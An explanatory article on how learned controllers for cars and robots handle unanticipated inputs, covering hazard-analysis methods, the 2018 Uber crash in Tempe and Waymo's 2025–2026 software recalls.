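# Designing learned controllers for inputs nobody anticipated

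## Learned controllers and the inputs their designers did not expect

A learned controller is software that controls a physical system and is trained on data or in simulation instead of being written rule by rule. Engineers have built them for cars, aircraft, robots and insulin pumps. They choose the training data and tests before the system goes into use, but roads, weather and users keep producing new situations afterwards. An unanticipated input is any user action, sensor reading or situation, or any combination of these, that the design team did not consider.

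### The control loop

A car keeping its lane is enough to show the parts. The state is the set of quantities that describe the car at one moment, such as its distance from the middle of the lane, its heading and its speed. The action is what the controller commands, here how sharply to turn. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, write the whole arrangement in two lines:

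uₜ = π(xₜ)

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ)

The controller π maps the state x at time t to an action u. The dynamics f, meaning the physics of the car and road, then map that state and action to the next state, which becomes the controller's next input. This feedback makes the system a closed loop. In open-loop control, the controller would issue its actions without observing the road again.

Control normally works only because of feedback. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone holding a height of 10 metres. Its barometer is noisy and gusts push the drone up and down, but the controller keeps comparing the estimated height with the desired one and adjusting the throttle to reduce the difference.

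Learned models can be used at several points in this loop. A perception model turns camera, radar or laser readings into a description of the scene. A prediction model estimates where the other cars and pedestrians will go next, and a planning or control model picks the path or the steering command. Some systems combine all of these in one network. In openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from the company comma.ai, a learned model takes camera images and outputs steering commands directly. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a conventional cruise controller still sets the speed, using radar and an estimate of the car ahead.

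### An answer for every input

A neural network applies a fixed series of arithmetic operations to its input. A network trained to steer a car therefore turns any image of the right size into a steering command, whether the image shows a motorway at noon or was taken through a lens covered in mud. It does so even when the image is unlike the training data, unless its designers add a way to withhold the command.

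Detecting unfamiliar inputs is hard. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, explains why. Camera images contain so many numbers that, compared pixel by pixel, every image is far from every other, so it is unclear what it would mean for the training data to "cover" a new one. The network's internal features are a better basis for comparison, but training shapes them only as far as the task requires. Dietterich's *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (2025) describes an experiment in which a network learned six classes of small photographs and was then given images from four new classes. Most of the new images landed near the centre of the network's feature space, away from the known classes, but others fell inside the clusters for known classes, where a detector that relies on those features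 cannot pick them out.

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the training data and the data a system receives in use. The National Academies committee traces it to three causes. The training data may miss some of the conditions the system has to work in, or it may come from a simulator that differs from the world. The mix of cases may also change, so that cases that were rare in training become common. For example, a medical imaging model trained at a university hospital does worse at a hospital for veterans. Roboticists use the term "out-of-distribution inputs". *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) argues that it matters how competently the whole robot behaves under such inputs, not only how its model scores in isolation.

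### How small errors grow

A photo classifier that makes a mistake gets its next photo regardless. A lane-keeping controller that makes a mistake has changed its next photo.

Suppose each steering decision adds an error of 1 centimetre. If the controller also removes a tenth of the car's existing offset at every step, the offset levels off at 10 centimetres. If the controller instead responds wrongly to off-centre views and enlarges the existing offset by a tenth at every step, the same 1-centimetre errors put the car about 1.6 metres off after 30 steps, which is enough to cross a lane marking. At ten decisions a second, that takes three seconds.

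Controllers trained purely by imitation are prone to the second case, because good human drivers rarely drift and their recordings contain few examples of recovering. Goff and colleagues trained one policy (the field's word for a trained controller) on human recordings alone and two others in simulators where the policy's own steering determined what it met next. On recorded drives, the imitation-only policy was slightly more accurate than the other two, with an average trajectory error of 0.361 against 0.369 and 0.394. In a closed-loop test that started the car slightly off position, the imitation-only policy settled properly in the lane in 5 of 24 scenarios, while the other two each did so in all 24.

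Simchowitz and colleagues constructed control problems in which disturbances die out by themselves and the expert is smooth and predictable. They proved that, even in these problems, any smooth, deterministic imitator that learns only from the expert's recordings makes larger errors in operation than on the recordings, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This happens because the recordings are consistent with more than one possible system, and a correction that steadies one can destabilise another. This is a worst-case result, so lane-keeping systems do not necessarily all behave this way. More varied demonstrations reduce the problem, as does committing to short sequences of actions at a time. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) calls the error on the recordings "on-expert error" and the error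 in operation "trajectory error", and a low on-expert error does not guarantee a low trajectory error.

In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested several recent planners on 433 street scenes reconstructed from real drives. One of them, DrivoR, scores 93.7 on an offline benchmark but failed 217 of the scenes, 140 of them by leaving the road or its route. DrivoR had never trained in that simulator, so unfamiliar imagery probably caused some of these failures. Comparing versions of their own system gives clearer evidence. A controller that started from openpilot and was trained on human recordings failed 56 scenes by leaving the road or its route. Further training on situations the controller had itself got into, mostly with a teacher program supplying the path back, cut these failures to 16. Front collisions stayed at 15, and the further training had not covered braking.

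### Four kinds of surprise

Designers of driving systems know that stop signs sometimes appear in fog, snow and darkness, but these cases are rare. Training usually minimises the average error, which errors on rare cases barely affect. The National Academies committee shows photographs of stop signs in ordinary and harsh conditions, and expects a system trained on the ordinary ones to perform poorly on the others. More data from harsh conditions is a plausible remedy, since the designers know what to collect.

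On 11 December 2023, a driverless Waymo taxi in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards. The pickup stayed at an angle across a turn lane and a traffic lane as it moved. According to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), the software had wrongly predicted how the towed vehicle would move. Pickups, tow trucks and turn lanes are all ordinary, but this combination of them was new. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt, but the second collision shows that every car in a fleet running the same software has the same weakness at the same time.

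A learned controller can meet a kind of input that nobody listed. Dietterich's example is the OneWheel, an electric board that a rider balances on a single wheel. For a period it was already on the street but in nobody's training data, though anyone can list it now. The National Academies committee calls settings where this keeps happening "open worlds".

A user may do something unintended, as when a passenger accidentally blocks a sensor or knocks a switch. Participants in a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation wrote in *Science of Safe AI* (2025) that designers should assume users will make errors, game the system and use it for purposes it was not built for. Unlike fog, a user can also respond to what the controller does, which can lead to situations that neither would have produced alone.

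These kinds overlap, and where a case belongs depends on what a particular team had thought of by a particular date.

Component failure is a separate problem, in which a dead camera or a broken wire stops the system from working as built. Engineers have long-established methods for handling it, such as duplicate parts. In Phoenix, Waymo reported a wrong prediction but no broken part. Car makers have a separate standard, ISO 21448, for harm that arises without any fault.

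Deliberate attacks are different because the attacker searches for the input that does the most damage. In a well-known demonstration, a change too faint for the human eye to see made an image network label a school bus as an ostrich. That exact pattern would almost never appear on a road by chance, but an attacker could create it on purpose. Safety estimates based on how often inputs occur by chance are therefore of little use for judging the risk of attack.

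### The vocabulary of safety engineering

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. A car drifting over the centre line is in a hazardous state even if the road is empty and no harm follows. A triggering condition is a circumstance that causes a weakness in the system to produce hazardous behaviour. For example, low sun on worn lane markings can be a triggering condition for a controller that depends on seeing the lines.

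The operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which designers intend the system to work, such as motorways by day in good weather. It limits what they have to consider, but they still cannot anticipate everything that could appear under those conditions, such as a OneWheel on a dry road at noon.

Robustness means keeping acceptable behaviour when inputs or physical conditions differ from those expected. The National Academies committee distinguishes it from reliability, which is good performance under expected conditions, and from resilience, which is performing or recovering under conditions that nobody predicted. The committee judges that machine learning researchers have concentrated on reliability, have more recently begun to study robustness, and have done little work on resilience.

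Strictly, verification means showing by proof or exhaustive computation that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set. Safety engineers also use the word for any check, including testing, that a system meets its written requirements. They use "validation" for checking whether those requirements are the right ones.

### Two ideas of evidence

Safety engineers and machine-learning researchers mean different things when they say a system works. A safety engineer starts from the operational design domain, lists the possible harms with their severity and probability, adds safeguards, and assembles a "safety case", an argument in which evidence backs each claim. A machine-learning researcher typically gathers a large data set, often one collected for another purpose, trains on most of it, and reports the average accuracy on the rest. The theory behind the machine-learning approach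 gives guarantees only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data.

The National Academies committee cites 97.0 percent accuracy as the best result on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test, and an error rate of one in a billion as a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The two figures are not quite comparable, because safety targets are often rates per hour of operation, and because a car takes many pictures of the same object, so one wrong label need not cause an accident. Still, a classifier with 99.9 percent accuracy would mislabel one picture in a thousand, so better models alone seem unlikely to close the gap. The committee, whose report describes the field as of the end of 2024, concludes that engineers must build systems that stay safe even when their learned parts make mistakes.

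*Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) reports how two committee members explain the divide between safety engineering and machine learning. Dietterich contrasts average-case accuracy with worst-case accuracy. George Pappas, who chaired the committee, points to design philosophy: safety engineers restrict the domain until they can reach the performance they need, while machine-learning researchers try to build a model that works everywhere. An unanticipated input is a problem for both fields because it barely affects average accuracy and is missing from the safety engineer's list of expected conditions.

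### The competing strategies

In the traditional approach, catalogue-and-mitigate, designers list hazardous situations and add a countermeasure for each. They extend the list when something new goes wrong, as Waymo did when it began sending out a software fix nine days after the Phoenix collisions. For learned components, designers also use the list to choose training data, and they require a set level of accuracy in every scenario. The approach relies on the list containing the situations that matter, or on the missing ones being discovered without much harm. Dietterich describes systems built this way as robust to the hazards their designers knew about but vulnerable to new ones.

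Robustness training tries to prepare a controller for unexpected inputs without a complete list of them. Some designers expose the controller to a broad range of disturbances, for example through domain randomization, which varies the simulated physics at random, and hope that what it learns carries over to conditions they never simulated. Others search for scenarios that cause failures. AdvSim, a method Dietterich cites, does this by altering the paths of other vehicles in simulation. The altered scenarios raised one driving system's collisions by 376 percent, and after retraining on them the system still collided in 17.7 percent of cases. Robustness training assumes that real conditions fall within or near the range of variation the designers chose.

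Verification offers the strongest result, a guarantee that a property holds for every input in a specified set, including inputs no tester would have thought to try. It requires engineers to define both the set and the property mathematically. They can do this for "never command a turn towards a nearby aircraft", but nobody has a comparable formula for "there is a pedestrian in this image". The National Academies committee also judged that verification methods could handle only models orders of magnitude smaller than the perception models in use.

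A runtime monitor is designed on the assumption that the learned controller will fail at some point. It watches the controller in operation and passes control to a fallback, which may be a simpler controller, a safe manoeuvre or a human. The monitor must detect problems in time, and the fallback must be safe from whatever state the system is in when it takes over. The monitor may also depend on the same imperfect sensors as the controller. For example, a car that must stop operating in fog needs to detect fog, and if the detector is itself a learned vision model, it will sometimes miss the fog.

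## How the 2018 Tempe crash escaped a list of hazards

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own sensors and driving software. One Uber employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to take over in an emergency.

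The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the car's records from Uber, and its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timeline of the software's output. Herzberg crossed where there was no crosswalk, as people in cities often do. Uber knew this and trained its operators with motorised dummies that played jaywalking pedestrians. Operators told investigators that they routinely met real jaywalkers, but the software had no provision for them.

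### The last six seconds

Uber's software labeled every detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". The label determined what goal the software assumed the object had. For example, it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would keep moving along that lane. The software combined the assumed goal with the object's tracking history (its earlier positions) to predict a path.

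Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the tracking history and treated the object as new. It gave an object labelled "other" no goal, treated it as stationary, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, a laser sensor) | Standing still | None |
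| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering no longer possible; one-second delay begins |
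| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert sounds; gentle slowdown begins |
| 0.02 | | | Operator turns the wheel |

The car was travelling at about 44 mph for most of this time and hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It had slowed for a right turn just ahead on its route.

Uber deliberately added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency the software withheld braking for a second while it checked whether the danger was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over during that second. If braking within those limits could still prevent a collision after the delay, the car braked. Otherwise the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, without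 braking hard to soften the impact.

By a rough calculation, the car needed about 40 metres to stop from 44 mph within those limits, and it was more than 100 metres away when its radar first detected Herzberg. It could have stopped in time by braking a little over two seconds before impact. With 1.2 seconds left, it had only about 22 metres. Even if it had started braking then, it would have hit her at more than 30 mph, because the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. The wrong predictions in the preceding seconds therefore did more harm than the delay.

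Other accounts of these seconds differ. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes the software alerting the operator as the delay began, but according to the NTSB, no alert sounded until the delay ended. Streetsblog's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) puts detection of the emergency at 1.3 seconds before impact, a preliminary figure that investigators later revised to 1.2.

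### The operator's part

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

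Marc Green, a critic of the NTSB's findings, objects to this ranking. He argues that the operator was bound to lose vigilance after so many routine trips on the same route, so naming her as the cause blames her for the circumstances she was put in. The NTSB's own evidence partly supports him. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and according to research cited in the NTSB's report, people are poor at monitoring automation and get worse as it fails less often. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew of each car from two operators to one. This doesn't excuse watching a show at the wheel, but it means that an inattentive operator was foreseeable.

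### What the design left out

According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software assigned no explicit goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a path from the person's measured speed and direction, as long as it kept labelling them a pedestrian. This description is narrower than one passage of the final report, which reads as if the software could not recognise pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

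The car's software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, so adding "pedestrians may cross anywhere" to its list of goals would not have been enough on its own. The failure came from the combination of a person pushing a bicycle, an unstable label, and a rule that discarded her earlier positions each time the label changed. When the label held for a moment, the goal attached to it was travel along the lane rather than across it.

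After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed, and added crossing mid-block as a possible goal for pedestrians. It also removed the delay and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash. In Uber's simulation of the same events, a later version of the software labelled Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The simulation is good evidence that the new software handled this crossing, but weaker evidence about others, because Uber made the changes with this one in mind.

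### Failure mode and effects analysis

Uber's test division had no formal safety plan at the time and no dedicated safety manager, but we can still ask what a conventional hazard analysis would have found. To avoid hindsight, we should count a hazard only if analysts could have listed it from what Uber knew the day before the crash.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the parts or functions of a system and ask how each one can fail. They trace the effect of each failure on the parts that depend on it, and then on the whole vehicle. They usually score each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and deal with the highest scores first.

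An FMEA limited to broken parts would have missed this crash. It would have listed a dead lidar or a jammed brake, but the car recorded no sensor or system failure on that trip. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) argues that methods built on reliability theory are inadequate for hazards that arise from component interactions, software failure or human error.

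An FMEA of the software's functions could have found the failure that the list missed. One function was to label objects, and it could fail by changing the label of an object that had not changed. The next function, path prediction, would then lose the object's earlier positions, so the car might treat a moving person as stationary and fail to brake. Analysts could have written this entry without imagining a woman with a bicycle, because labelling errors are normal in perception software and the rule about tracking history was in Uber's own design.

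Scoring the entry correctly would have been harder. A single label change did limited damage, because the software began using tracking history again within a few tenths of a second. Repeated changes over several seconds were the danger, so an analyst who pictured one isolated error might reasonably have given the entry a low priority.

### System-theoretic process analysis

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for systems that can cause harm even when every part works as built. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) sets out the procedure. Analysts first define the accidents they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Then they examine each control action, such as braking, and ask whether providing it or failing to provide it could be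 hazardous. Current practice also covers actions that come too early or too late, or that last for the wrong length of time. Analysts call each hazardous case an "unsafe control action" and finally look for reasons it might occur, including wrong information reaching the controller.

For Uber's car, the accident to prevent is hitting a person, and the hazard is that the car is on course to hit someone and has too little room to stop. Both the software and the operator could brake, so the analysis should cover both.

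| Controller | Unsafe control action | What Uber knew before the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Does not brake for a person crossing the car's path | Operators routinely met people crossing mid-block |
| Software | Brakes too late in an emergency | The one-second delay was a design choice |
| Software | Brakes hard when nothing is there | Fear of false alarms was the reason for the delay |
| Operator | Does not take over while the software withholds braking | No alert sounded during the delay, and operators had broken the phone policy |

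The last row is the most likely to have caught the crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who broke its ban on using phones. It also knew that its software would withhold emergency braking without warning the operator, whom it relied on to brake. Together, these facts reveal a situation in which neither the software nor the operator brakes, whatever caused the software to miss the obstacle.

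STPA helps when inputs are hard to anticipate because a car has only a few control actions. Analysts can go through all of them, even though they could never list every reason why one might go wrong. Countermeasures that work regardless of the reason are especially valuable. The car already had one, Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber switched it off during automated driving because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands.

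Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its own system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably somewhat optimistic because the simulations assumed the sensors worked ideally. Uber fixed both technical problems after the crash and ran Volvo's system alongside its own when it resumed testing in December 2018.

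Adding the entry to the hazard list would not have guaranteed any of this, because Uber had already recognised jaywalking as a danger and made the operator responsible for handling it. An analysis would have helped only if someone had the authority to reject that decision.

### Comparing the methods

*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared STPA with FMEA and with fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works down to its possible causes. STPA was on average 12 percent more effective than FMEA and 21 percent more effective than fault trees, and both differences were statistically significant. FMEA had 30 percent more coverage than fault trees. Participants took an average of 22 minutes longer with STPA than with FMEA. The researchers found no significant difference in how easy the methods were to understand or use.

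The evidence on speed is mixed, since the 2019 cooperative-driving paper cites a study of a four-wheel-drive system in which STPA was much faster than the alternatives. More importantly, a method's performance in an exercise is only indirect evidence of how many accidents it prevents. A 12 percent advantage over FMEA is useful, but it is not evidence that either method finds nearly all hazards.

Companies can also combine methods. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo says it draws on fault trees, FMEA and STPA, as well as its own hazard analysis for the software that decides how the car behaves. It values STPA for finding dangerous interactions that are not obvious when each component is examined separately.

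### ISO 21448 and unknown scenarios

ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for cars, deals with malfunctions, while its companion, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), deals with systems that are hazardous even when nothing has broken. Its term for the underlying weakness is a "functional insufficiency", of which there are two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in what the designers asked for, such as Uber's missing goal for pedestrians crossing mid-block. A performance insufficiency is a technical limitation, such as software that cannot reliably label a person pushing a bicycle.

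The triggering condition in Tempe was a person walking a bicycle across the lanes away from a crosswalk. ISO 21448 treats an inattentive driver separately, as "indirect misuse", because inattention removes the chance of correcting the software's error but does not cause the error. Manufacturers have to consider such misuse when it is reasonably foreseeable. The standard did not bind Uber in 2018, because even a preliminary version did not appear until 2019 and the standard covers systems installed in series-production vehicles.

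Engineers using the standard sort scenarios into four areas, according to whether the team knows about them and whether they are hazardous:

- **Known and not hazardous:** the team has identified the scenario and the system handles it.
- **Known and hazardous:** the team has identified a problem and must fix it, restrict the system's use, or show that the remaining risk is acceptable.
- **Unknown and hazardous:** the system would behave dangerously, but nobody has identified the scenario yet.
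- **Unknown and not hazardous:** nobody has considered the scenario, but the system would handle it.

Analysis and testing move scenarios from unknown to known, and design changes make hazardous ones safe. For Uber, people crossing mid-block belonged among the known hazardous scenarios. Uber probably did not yet know that its software could repeatedly relabel a person with a bicycle.

Manufacturers cannot evaluate unknown scenarios one by one, so they have to judge their combined risk. They first set an acceptance criterion based on traffic statistics, for instance no more than one accident in a given number of kilometres. Then they set a validation target that would show the criterion is met, such as a certain number of hours of driving without hazardous behaviour. ISO's examples use letters in place of numbers because suitable values depend on the market and the function.

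*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes several principles for choosing the criterion. One requires the new system to be at least as good overall as what it replaces. Another, "positive risk balance", requires the system's safety benefits to outweigh the risks it introduces. A third requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable.

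This approach can give a defensible estimate without naming any unknown scenario, if testing resembles later use and is long enough to reveal rare events. The Tempe route shows how hard those conditions are to meet. Uber's fleet had driven the 11.2-mile loop about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles if every trip was complete. An operator could step in throughout, so those miles tested the software and the operator together and could not show what would happen when both failed at once.

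### When the driver is the safeguard

Relying on a human can also make a hazard look less serious in a safety analysis. Under ISO 26262, analysts rate each hazard by its severity, how often the relevant situation arises, and how easily someone can control the outcome. The lowest rating is "QM", for which ordinary quality management is enough, followed by A through D, with D the most demanding. A life-threatening hazard in a common situation rates D if it is difficult or impossible to control, but only B if a driver can easily control it.

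Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm show how this can hide a problem. In their example, a perception system wrongly classifies a road as suitable for hands-off driving and lets the driver release the wheel. The function gets a QM rating under ISO 26262, partly because the driver remains responsible for the car. Analysing the same function under ISO 21448 reveals a potentially severe hazard that needs its own assessment of residual risk. They propose using several different kinds of sensing to check that the car is inside its operational design domain.

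Abbaspour and colleagues trace the error to a possible flaw in what the perception model has learned. Such flaws are the subject of ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles that supplements the other two standards. They recommend using all three together, so that a low rating for malfunctions does not exempt a learned component from further analysis. That would help with cases like Tempe, where the weak point was the assumption that a person would intervene.

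### Safety cases and the rules in 2026

Newer rules rely less on a fixed list of tests and more on a safety case, which must show that a vehicle is safe enough for the market, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. The manufacturer starts with an overall claim and divides it into narrower ones.

A safety case for Uber's test car might have claimed that the operator would brake whenever the software did not. An assessor could then have asked for evidence that operators watched the road. Uber told investigators that managers spot-checked videos from the cameras facing the operators, but it could not document how often, and it had evidence of operators using their phones. The claim would have been difficult to defend. However, the quality of a safety case depends on the people who challenge it, and a company could still write a persuasive argument that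 omitted a hazard nobody had noticed.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, also uses safety cases. It gives developers long lists of topics to consider and requires them to track indicators during operation that could reveal a false assumption in the safety case. This gives them a way to respond to surprises after release, although someone still has to choose indicators that will detect the surprises that matter.

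On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle regulation adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. They are Global Technical Regulation No. 26, as Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports, and a corresponding regulation for vehicle approval, which the vehicle-rule tracking site GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as No. 185. Manufacturers must run a safety management system, submit a safety case, and test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. They must also monitor their vehicles after release and report on them, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

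According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained in March that the drafts relied more on these processes than on strict pass/fail tests. This suits situations that nobody can write a test for in advance, but it also leaves much to the judgement of manufacturers and assessors. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomes the rules as the start of an evolving framework, not as definitive validation of the technology.

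After the UN adopts the global regulation, countries that signed the agreement behind it still have to bring some or all of it into their own rules, according to a notice in the US Federal Register. In 2019 the NTSB recommended that US regulators require companies testing automated cars to submit safety self-assessments, and that regulators evaluate those assessments. In July 2026 the US road safety regulator was still working on voluntary guidance, which might include a chapter on safety cases, and was accepting comments until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

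Work on a second phase of the UN rules has begun. Proposals dated 2 October 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, include an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect an entire fleet. Such a plan would apply to cases like the two Waymo collisions in Phoenix.

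## Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had 4,488 driverless cars in November 2026. US law requires it to report any safety defect it finds in them to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. These reports show catalogue-and-mitigate in daily use, and later events give some idea of how well each countermeasure worked.

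Waymo owns the whole fleet and normally carries out a recall by updating the software remotely, sometimes before it files the recall report. Its Field Safety Committee reviews incidents and can restrict where the cars drive or order a software change. A separate Safety Board decides whether to issue a recall.

In May 2025, Waymo recalled 1,212 cars whose older software could drive them into gates, chains and similar barriers (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, 2025). It filed five more recalls between December 2025 and November 2026.

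| Filed | Vehicles | Triggering condition | Incidents reported | Remedy | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Waiting for a school bus that the car seems to be blocking | 12 citations | Software update | More violations and a new federal inquiry |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Deep water on a faster road | 1 | Limits based on weather and maps | Service paused in Georgia and Texas |
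| June 2026 | 3,871 | Freeway construction zones | 13 | Software update and operational changes | 11 more closed-lane incidents |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Closed freeway lanes | 11 | No final remedy yet; no freeway rides | California's ban still in force |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | An officer directing traffic disappears from view | 1 collision | Software update | Too recent to judge |

### Stopped school buses

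Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, and stay stopped. Waymo's designers knew this, and the cars did stop or slow down, but some then drove on while the bus still had its stop arm out.

Waymo's explanation is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In a release dated 20 August 2025, Waymo changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved off to clear the way. The first known case came on 22 September, shortly after the release reached most of the fleet.

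Everything about the bus was familiar. Waymo had changed a third part of the software, and that change brought two sensible rules into conflict, "stay stopped for a school bus" and "don't block a bus". Engineers could have tested either rule alone and found nothing wrong. The same problem can arise whenever countermeasures are added one by one, because each new one can interfere with those already there.

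Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo sent out a fix that gave priority to staying stopped. The company knew of 12 citations connected with the behaviour, and no collisions.

Austin's school district still counted at least five violations after the fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. The district had documented 19 violations by the time it asked Waymo to stop driving while children were being picked up and dropped off. Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, raised that request with the company.

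One later case had a quite different cause. At about 7:55 in the morning on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The November fix may have worked as intended here, because the car waited until a person gave it the wrong answer.

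In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it was reviewing happened after Waymo finished the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. That is some evidence of improvement, although schools were on summer holiday for a good part of that period.

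### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and kept going. Waymo described the defect as slowing without stopping on faster roads.

The perception software had therefore worked, at least in part. The car still had to respond to water of uncertain depth, which is hard because a shallow puddle and a dangerous flood can look alike. A car that stopped for every possible flood would be stranded whenever it rained hard. Uber faced a similar trade-off in Tempe, where it delayed emergency braking to avoid reacting to false alarms.

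As an interim measure, Waymo narrowed its cars' operational design domain on the day of the incident, using weather restrictions and map changes to keep them away from faster roads that might flood. This works without any improvement in the driving software, but someone has to predict where and when roads will flood. NHTSA noted on 11 May that Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy.

The restrictions probably missed some places. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

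### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. The first incidents in the construction-zone recall happened five months later. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the sequence of events.

One Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a ramp-closure sign into a planned construction zone on 11 April 2026, and five more did something similar on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it introduced measures to help the cars identify closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones marking a closure into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and began looking for the root causes.

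The Bay Area cars had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second possibility resembles the school-bus problem, because a rule meant to keep the car safe may have led it into a different danger. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the May incidents, said the car sped up among construction signs and lights, with police in the distance.

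The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo's remedy had several parts:

- The software became better at recognising construction zones.
- It gave them higher priority over other freeway hazards.
- It slowed the car when it detected that it might already be inside one.
- Waymo improved its advance information about planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one.

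Slowing down inside a suspected construction zone is especially useful because it can limit the harm no matter why the car entered. The other changes depend more on recognising a closure in time.

Waymo began the update on 16 June and finished it by 29 June. According to the federal filing, Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, while Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* puts the start in July.

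The problem then recurred. In its November filing, Waymo listed eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). None led to a collision or injury.

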